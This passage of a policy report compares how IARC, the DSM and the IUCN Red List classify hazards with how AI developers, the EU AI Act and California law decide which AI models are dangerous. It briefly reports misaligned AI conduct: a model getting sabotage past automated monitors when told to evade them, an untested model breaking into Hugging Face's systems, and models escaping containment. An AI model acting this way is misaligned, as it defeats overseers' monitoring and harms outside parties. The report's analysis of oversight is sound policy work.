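# Lessons from scientific classification bodies for deciding which AI systems are dangerous

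## What does a scientific classification body do?

In 2026 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified a flame retardant called TCPP as "probably carcinogenic to humans". *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* (Lachenmeier, Arrandale and colleagues, 2026) reported that manufacturers use TCPP in polyurethane foam and produce it in large quantities, and that IARC had never evaluated it before. The classification gave regulators, employers and courts an official finding to act on, but it did not ban TCPP or limit exposure to it, because IARC has no power to do either. Some of them have committed in advance to act on IARC's findings. California, for example, keeps a public list of chemicals known to cause cancer, and an IARC finding is one way a chemical can be added to it.

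IARC is a classification body, meaning an organisation whose experts place things in official categories by published criteria. Psychiatrists have one for mental disorders, and conservation biologists have one for species at risk of extinction. In the last few years, governments and AI companies have taken on the similar task of deciding which AI systems are dangerous enough to need special safeguards, for example because a system could substantially help someone with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The older bodies have been classifying things for half a century or more, and much of their record, including their mistakes, is public.

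### Hazard and risk

This report distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", though the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm under some circumstances, while risk is the chance and size of harm given actual exposure, use and safeguards. Drain cleaner can burn a child's throat, and that hazard is the same whether the bottle stands in a locked cupboard or open on the kitchen floor. The risk is close to nil in the cupboard and high on the floor.

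IARC classifies hazards. In the Preamble to its Monographs, the rule book for its evaluations, IARC (2019) undertakes to name cancer hazards "even when risks appear to be low in some exposure scenarios", because low exposure may be very widespread and exposure is unknown for many populations. In *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004), all then at IARC, add that accidents and unforeseen uses can turn a hazard with little present risk into a harmful one. This approach seems right, but it makes the labels easy to misread, because IARC's categories grade how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. IARC itself took until 2019 to correct the title of the series, which had promised an evaluation of carcinogenic "risk" since 1971 and now uses the word "hazards".

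A category on the conservationists' list, by contrast, expresses a risk, because it depends on the threats a species faces. A psychiatric diagnosis describes a condition that a person already has, so it expresses neither hazard nor risk. For AI, the IARC sense of hazard is the closest fit to what a laboratory test can show. A model's ability to write working attack code is the same on an isolated server as on a public website, but whether anyone is harmed depends on who can reach the model and what safeguards are in place.

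### Three bodies

IARC was founded in 1965 and is based in Lyon. Member governments pay its core budget, and it also receives research grants. It soon began receiving requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens, and in 1971 its Governing Council resolved to publish monographs on the subject. For each volume, IARC recruits a separate Working Group of scientists, not its own staff, to make the judgements. The group meets in Lyon for about eight days to finish the review and agree on a category. The group that judged talc and the industrial chemical acrylonitrile in June 2024 had 29 members from 13 countries, according to the meeting summary, *Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile*. IARC calls anything it evaluates an "agent", including chemicals, viruses, radiation and occupations, such as painter.

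About every five years, an advisory group recommends which agents IARC should evaluate next, drawing on nominations that any member of the public can submit. The programme's 142nd meeting considered three plasticisers that the latest group had marked as high priority, and IARC (2026) announced the results in its July newsletter. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026) lists 1,060 agents classified by then: 135 as carcinogenic to humans, 98 as probably carcinogenic, 329 as possibly carcinogenic, and 498 as not classifiable. IARC has therefore concluded, for nearly half the agents it has examined, that the evidence does not permit a judgment either way. That is a respectable conclusion for a scientific body, but it may be of little use to a regulator waiting for a decision.

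The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, belongs to the American Psychiatric Association (APA), a professional society that pays for the revisions and earns money from selling the book. The APA published the first edition in 1952. The current one, DSM-5-TR, is a 2022 revision of the text of the fifth edition. A task force and a set of expert panels do the work. Between 2016 and 2019 they included 92 US-based physicians, 86 on panels and six on the task force, according to BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry*. Published counts of the disorders in the manual range from about 160 to more than 500, largely depending on whether the counter treats subtypes as separate disorders. Such a wide range suggests that the boundaries between disorders are not firm.

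The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), based in Gland, Switzerland, publishes the Red List of Threatened Species. Its members are governments and private conservation groups. Members' dues, government grants and private donations fund the union's work, and partner organisations pay part of the list's cost. Scientists outside the headquarters, many of them volunteers, do most of the assessments. IUCN has specialist groups for seals, antelopes, marine turtles and many other kinds of animal and plant. BirdLife International, a conservation partnership, assesses birds. Its latest complete review covered 11,185 species and took thousands of experts nine years, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI) supplies many of the tree assessments, which now cover more than 50,000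 species, according to its *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026).

In October 2025 the Red List held 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened with extinction. By 3 December 2026 it held 180,090, of which 50,633 were threatened, according to an IUCN announcement reported in Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). On both dates, 28% of the species on the list were threatened. This percentage can't be extended to all the world's species, because assessors have reached only about 7% of those that scientists have described, according to *IUCN Red List*, a page from Greece's environment agency, NECCA. Assessors have also favoured animals over plants and fungi, and forests over other habitats.

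The Red List adds species much faster than IARC classifies agents. IARC has classified about 1,060 agents in 55 years, while the Red List grew by some 7,500 species in fourteen months. This is partly because IARC brings a new committee to Lyon for every volume, whereas IUCN delegates the judging to groups around the world and relies on a common set of rules to keep them consistent. An AI authority could use committees if it had only a handful of models to judge each year, but probably not if it had to judge every modified version of every model.

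### Four jobs

Classifying something and acting on the classification involve four jobs: setting the criteria, judging the evidence in the case at hand, assigning the category, and attaching legal consequences to it. The last is usually a political job. Newspapers sometimes confuse these jobs, writing as if IARC banned chemicals or the DSM committed people to hospital, which neither does. According to Cogliano and colleagues, the US National Research Council drew an older, partly overlapping distinction between "risk assessment", the use of scientific data to describe the health effects of an exposure, and "risk management", the weighing of policy options in light of economic, social and political concerns.

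| Job | IARC Monographs | DSM | Red List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | IARC, with advice from outside experts | APA task force and panels | IUCN |
| Judging the evidence | Working Group | APA panels for a disorder, the clinician for a patient | Specialist groups and partners such as BirdLife |
| Assigning the category | The same Working Group | The clinician | The same assessors, subject to review |
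| Attaching legal consequences | Governments | Legislatures, courts and public insurers | Governments, alone or by treaty |

The DSM column differs from the others because the APA's experts decide what counts as, say, major depression, but never meet the patients. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians then use that definition to diagnose individual people. IARC's Working Group, by contrast, rules on the particular agent. Classifying AI systems also involves two separate tasks, defining what would make a model dangerous and determining whether a given model fits that definition. A well-drafted definition does not help much if the people who apply it lack the skill, access or independence to do so properly.

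IARC also limits the role that the people who write its rules play in individual cases. Its staff organise the meeting, search the literature and may draft text, but during the evaluation they may only explain what the Preamble means. The agency makes no recommendations about regulation, which it regards as the responsibility of individual governments and organisations.

Other arrangements bring judging the evidence closer to deciding what to do about it. The US government publishes its own *Report on Carcinogens*, which Congress ordered in 1978. Three scientific committees review each proposed listing, but the report needs the approval of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet. Under the US Endangered Species Act, federal wildlife agencies judge the evidence and list the species, and the listing brings legal protection. This avoids a gap between finding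 a danger and acting on it. The drawback is that the officials who weigh the evidence know what consequences their decision will have, and so does everyone who wants to influence them.

Scientific classification can also be less separate from regulation than it formally appears. California voters created the state's list of carcinogens in 1986 through a ballot measure, Proposition 65, which also entitles citizens to information about their exposure. Cogliano and colleagues name IARC among the "authoritative bodies" whose findings can put a chemical on that list. Even when an IARC Working Group answers a purely scientific question, its answer can therefore require companies to change their labels.

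### Why good evidence does not settle the matter

Many of the things these bodies classify vary by degrees, so they set thresholds, which are the values or described abilities at which a thing passes into a higher category. In December 2026, for example, IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable, one step down in severity. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) gives the estimates behind the move: about 15,000 mature whales in the mid-1970s and about 45,000 now, which may still be 50 to 70% below the 1956 level. The population had been growing for decades and did not suddenly change when the label did. Two biologists could accept all of these estimates and still disagree about where "Endangered" should end.

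They could also disagree about the starting point. In 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern. The population has grown by roughly 28% since the 1970s, but IUCN still describes the species as significantly depleted compared with its numbers before European colonisation. A reader who takes those earlier numbers as the baseline will find "Least Concern" a strange name for the species' condition. The category is only a measure of how likely the species is to die out, and it is a reasonably good one.

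A classification body must also decide which mistake is worse. Any threshold will raise some false alarms and miss some real dangers, and moving it trades one kind of error for the other. A body cannot determine from data alone how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The problem is particularly stark in cancer research because the disease usually takes twenty years or more to appear, and people would go on being exposed while an agency waited for proof in humans. Cogliano and colleagues therefore call it "biologically plausible and prudent" to treat an agent as a cancer risk to humans when there is sufficient evidence in animals and no adequate data on people. This combines a scientific judgement, that the risk is plausible, with a judgement about what it is prudent to do when the science runs out. A manufacturer whose product turns out to be harmless to humans will have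 borne the cost of that caution.

Forecasts raise the same difficulty. In April 2026 IUCN placed the emperor penguin and the Antarctic fur seal in the same category, Endangered. The fur seal had already lost half its population since 2000. IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) bases the penguin's listing mainly on a projection that its population will halve by the 2080s as the sea ice changes. Giving a predicted loss the same label as one that has already happened is a policy choice, and a defensible one, since a list that waited for the collapse would do little to help prevent it. People who judge AI systems face a harder version of this choice, because the worst harms they worry about have not happened and there is no long series of past cases to project from.

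Finally, people stand to gain or lose from a classification. Cogliano and colleagues observe that the costs and benefits of reducing an exposure fall on different parts of society, which is one reason such decisions are controversial even among people who have read the same studies. According to the declarations of interest from the 2024 talc meeting, one person attended as a paid observer for the talc and acrylonitrile industries, and another serves as an expert witness in talc lawsuits. A psychiatric diagnosis can help someone get treatment, insurance cover or disability benefits, but it can also count against them in a custody case or a job application. A company whose AI model is officially labelled "dangerous" could face very expensive delays and extra duties, while the people the label protects may never learn that they were at risk.

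The quality of a label depends on the quality of the science, but also on who wrote the criteria, who applied them, what those people stood to gain, and what anyone could do about a mistake. This does not make classification arbitrary. IARC has settled these matters for substances, the APA for disorders and IUCN for species, each in its own way. The question for this report is which of their arrangements would help to decide which AI systems are dangerous.

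## Who decides today that an AI system is dangerous?

The company that built an AI system mostly decides whether it is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Each company tests its own models against its framework. Governments have begun to regulate this practice. The European Union can put a model in a category that carries extra duties, but the category mainly covers the most powerful models, and their makers still have to work out what is dangerous about them. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

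### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Safeguards during development make sense for a model that can break into computers, because it could do harm without being released.

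Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks at every level of severity, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might qualify. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI's staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all of them in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6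 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. It also got from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first time it had given any model that label. The decision took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in any detail. OpenAI could have argued on that basis that Astra fell short of the threshold, but it did not.

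OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). "Critical" describes the hazard, while the decision to release depends on the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, and automated monitors watch the model whenever it uses tools. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes got sabotage past those monitors when instructed to evade them.

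OpenAI's hazard judgement, that Astra is Critical, deserves more trust than its risk judgement, that the safeguards are sufficient. The Critical rating brought the company delays and extra costs, so it had little to gain by exaggerating the hazard, although a reputation for powerful models does help to sell them. The risk judgement, however, allowed OpenAI to start selling Astra. An outsider therefore has much more reason to want a second opinion on the safeguards, but the framework does not require one.

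OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. So the people responsible for the company's revenue can overrule the people who assess the danger, whereas IARC's staff cannot overrule a Working Group.

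### How the company weighs its evidence

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to satisfy California and EU law. It has three tiers for each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as mostly exploratory. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, the company has not settled on an approach, but it expects to rely more on monitoring how people use a model than on testing it before release.

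A model reaches OpenAI's second biological tier if it meaningfully helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI measures the help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because if the company compared each new model with the one before it, every model might look only slightly more dangerous and none would ever reach the second tier.

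Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities and, sometimes, expensive tests by outside organisations. It finally decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

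Two of OpenAI's working rules lean towards caution. It treats the best performance that testers get out of a model as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This resembles the precaution that Cogliano and colleagues defended for chemicals. But IARC has written down which combinations of evidence lead to which category, so outsiders can check whether a Working Group followed the rules. With a holistic judgement like OpenAI's, they can only ask whether they would have judged differently, and they would need to see the evidence to do that.

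It is also unclear how long these arrangements will last. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dates from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The early findings on Astra were one reason for the change. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to capabilities fails if the developer misjudges those capabilities.

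OpenAI designated Astra two weeks after that announcement, still using the thresholds of the old framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company is moving from a single decision before release to controls that begin during training. That is probably right, but it means OpenAI must judge how dangerous a model is before the model is finished.

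### Google and Anthropic

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition of its rules in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework defines five "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In biology and the other weapons fields, a model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google's baseline for measuring that help is a world without generative AI, much as OpenAI's baseline is 2021.

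Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Each critical level has an alert threshold just below it, which signals that a model may reach the critical level soon, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. The Red List has a comparable category, Near Threatened, for species that are close to qualifying as threatened. Google treats all versions of a model as one model if their basic abilities come from the same original training run. This saves it from classifying every variant separately, but someone has to notice when a variant has gained abilities that the original lacked.

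When a model reaches a critical level, Google decides how to protect the model files, whether to release the model, and to whom. In its February 2025 edition, Google made internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving the response. On 30 September 2026, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and restricted access to it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The following month it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels and has separate sections on tests by independent outsiders.

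Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved furthest from fixed levels. It released the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In that version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, each capability level had its own set of required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a level.

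Those determinations became harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if the model might have crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which it publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports covering all its released models.

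A Risk Report is closer to a risk assessment than to a classification. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reads as a chain of claims, such as "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This approach can take account of safeguards and of how people use the models. But a reader cannot reduce the result to a label, and a regulator would find it hard to base a duty on it. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is an unusual choice because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

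Anthropic has kept some thresholds but has revised them often. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These are very different standards, since researchers could become twice as productive but have too few computers to double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities. It also said it remains free to pause development when the policy does not require it, which gives outsiders less to rely on than the original commitment did. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as the current policy.

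Anthropic has given outsiders a formal role. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help to choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. This makes it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer, but the reviewers do not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

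Two models with identical abilities could get different labels depending on which company built them. All three companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research, for instance, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's threshold in version 3.1 was a doubling of the rate of progress. Google's lower threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and its higher one is a model that can replace any of its research teams at about the same cost. IARC, by contrast, applies the same criteria to a chemical no matter which company makes it.

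A company can also reorganise its assessors whenever it likes. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move in September from DeepMind, its research arm, to its public policy and government relations division. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders learned of both changes from the press. Neither change would necessarily have weakened the assessments, and moving assessors away from the people who build the models might even help.

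### The European route

The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can qualify in two ways.

A model enters automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since that is hard to measure, the Act also counts a model as having such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations (ten trillion trillion) to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

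The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some criteria concern the model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the quantity and quality of its training data, and the computing used. Others concern what it can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. The last two concern its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission can also consider how many individuals use it.

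The reach criteria measure exposure, so the EU category mixes hazard with risk, which IARC takes care not to do. The compute threshold counts the computing used to train a model, which measures neither hazard nor risk, and it may no longer catch the right models. It would miss a model that excels at designing toxins but took little computing to train, and it would include a harmless but very large one. Its great advantage is that developers can apply it before they finish training and without arguing about what "dangerous" means.

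Once a model is in the category, its provider must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most large developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which each company writes its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of its safety framework. So the EU decides which models need a danger assessment, and the company sets the danger levels and carries out the assessment under the Commission's supervision.

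On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, for two-year terms, to help it enforce the AI Act. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists model classification among the panel's subjects. The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions of Article 51 and so belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider.

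The Commission then decides how to respond. After informing a board of member-state representatives, it may demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model itself, and require safeguards or even the model's withdrawal from the market, but it is not obliged to do so. An IARC Working Group's vote that a chemical is carcinogenic settles the chemical's category, whereas an alert from the Scientific Panel only starts a process that a political institution finishes. The advantage is that the panel can act on suspicion, long before it could prove anything, while a body that had to justify a final classification would have to wait.

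After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, the panel's members contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether the EU had been affected and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November, mentions these questions but no qualified alert. At the second regular meeting, its first in person, the panel was still working out the scope of its projects on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

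This is a modest record, but the panel is only six months old. The questions about escapes may prove more useful than an early alert would have been. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were already well above the compute threshold, so the panel wasn't needed to bring them into the category. But the Commission lacked information about how those models had behaved inside the companies.

### California and Washington

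California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework.

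The state therefore defines catastrophe but has no list of dangerous models. It enforces the commitments each company sets for itself. This gives a company some reason to promise little, since it cannot break a commitment it never made. But because the frameworks are published, outsiders can compare them and notice when a company weakens one.

Measured by the four jobs that any classification involves, the arrangements compare as follows:

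| Job | Company frameworks alone | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | The company | EU legislators and the Commission | The company, within the state's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Judging the evidence | Company staff, with any outsiders they invite | The provider, then the Commission | The company |
| Assigning the category | Company leaders | Automatic under Article 51, or the Commission | The company |
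| Attaching consequences | The company | EU legislators | State legislators |

At the federal level, the main arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. Having outside auditors would still be better than having none, but standards for internal controls mostly concern how a company supervises its own work, and they might not help an auditor decide which models are dangerous.

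### Proposals for a shared scale

Two international groups of scientists already assess the evidence on AI. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and asked the panel's 40 members for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports that summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, does similar work on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with experts nominated by some 30 governments. Governments can learn from both groups what researchers know about, say, AI and biological weapons, but neither group designates models as dangerous. Their work resembles the literature review that comes before an IARC vote.

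Others want common danger levels. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, has worked on risk tiers that could apply across companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, is the most detailed American proposal. It objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and calls for a "common hazard scale" covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

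The paper takes two existing systems as its models. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could spread: beyond the site, across the site, or only near the facility. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels, each a set of laboratory precautions, ranging from basic hygiene to sealed suits. In both systems, the level determines what a facility or laboratory must do. IARC, by contrast, names the hazard and leaves the response to others. Levels tied to requirements would suit AI companies better than a bare label, because the companies need to know what to build.

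The analogy is weaker on measurement. An inspector can largely work out a nuclear facility's category from the type and amount of radioactive material it holds. An AI model has no comparable quantity, except perhaps its training compute, which is a poor guide to whether the model can help with a weapon. The agencies would have to define the levels by what a model can do, as the companies already try to do. Six months is a short time for half a dozen agencies to agree on those definitions.

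The proposal would also station federal examiners inside the leading companies, as bank regulators do at large banks, with full access to test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. Outsiders would then have nearly the same access as company staff. But the paper does not specify who would place a particular model on the scale. If the company did this and the examiners only checked the safeguards, the company would be judging its own model against the government's criteria.

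## How does IARC decide that something causes cancer?

IARC grades the evidence from three kinds of research separately, then combines the grades under a published table of rules. PFOA, a chemical that IARC moved into its top category in 2023, shows how this works. Manufacturers used PFOA for decades in products such as stain-resistant carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam. It breaks down extremely slowly, and researchers find it in people's blood all over the world.

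### From nomination to monograph

IARC had first classified PFOA in 2014, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". According to IARC (2023), the advisory group that recommended priorities for 2020–2024 wanted PFOA re-evaluated because of new studies of cancer in people, a large literature on how the chemical acts in the body, and an animal experiment whose results were still to come.

On 26 September 2022, IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2022) announced that a Working Group would evaluate PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, in November 2023. Scientists had two months to volunteer as members. Anyone with relevant studies could submit them until a month before the meeting.

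With few exceptions, the Working Group considers only studies that have appeared in the open scientific literature or are about to. A company can have its unpublished tests of a pesticide or drug considered only if it makes them public in enough detail for the group to check their quality and look for selective reporting. This rule excludes some evidence, but it lets anyone who doubts a classification read what the group read. Much of the evidence about dangerous AI models would not qualify, because it comes from internal evaluations that companies publish only in summary.

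After IARC's staff discard irrelevant papers, the members read the rest, judge the quality of each study and draft summaries before the meeting. Many members have published on the agent, so IARC requires someone unconnected with a study to write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it.

Thirty scientists from 11 countries met in Lyon from 7 to 14 November 2023. They first worked in four subgroups, covering exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms (the biological steps by which an agent could cause cancer). Each subgroup agreed on a text, and all but the exposure subgroup proposed a grade for their evidence. The whole group then reviewed every draft and adopted the grades, so each subgroup had to persuade specialists in other fields. The group also agreed on an overall category, which the chair had proposed from the table of rules.

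*Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* (Zahm, Bonde and colleagues, 2023) reported the result in a medical journal on 30 November, about two weeks after the meeting. IARC aims to publish the full volume within about nine months, but *Volume 135* (2025) came out on 14 February 2025, fifteen months after the meeting.

Nearly fourteen months passed between the announcement and the decision. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from suspecting that its Astra model was "Critical" to designating it as such. IARC could take that long because PFOA did not change during the process.

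### Grading each kind of evidence

IARC calls each kind of evidence a stream. For studies of cancer in humans there are four possible grades:

- **Sufficient:** the studies show a link between the agent and cancer, and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". Bias is a systematic error, as when people with cancer search their memories harder for past exposures than healthy people do. Confounding occurs when something else that goes along with the exposure, such as smoking, explains the link.
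- **Limited:** the studies show a link and a causal explanation is credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding.
- **Inadequate:** there are no studies, or they are too poor, too few or too inconsistent to support a conclusion.
- **Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity:** several good studies, covering the full range of exposures that people encounter, consistently find no link.

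The grades for animal studies have the same names, but the standards differ because experimenters control the exposure. Evidence is normally graded sufficient if the agent caused malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of malignant and benign ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if tumours increased in both sexes. Evidence is usually graded limited if it comes from one experiment that meets neither standard, or if it shows only benign tumours.

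Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate. The group mostly looks for ten "key characteristics" that known carcinogens tend to have, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Evidence of these characteristics counts most when it comes from people exposed to the agent, then from human cells or tissues, and then from other experimental systems, such as live animals. Strong mechanistic evidence can also count against a classification if it shows that the process that caused tumours in animals does not operate in humans.

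The exposure subgroup's work helps the others judge whether a study measured people's exposure properly, but exposure gets no grade and does not appear in the table. So a chemical that a few hundred workers handle could end up in the same category as one in everybody's drinking water.

### Combining the grades

These are the rules in the 2019 Preamble:

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Category |
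|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Group 1, carcinogenic to humans |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems; or limited; or inadequate | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in humans, human cells or experimental systems | Group 2A |
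| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with members in Group 1 or 2A | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only; or limited; or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in humans, human cells or experimental systems | Group 2B |
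| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 2B |
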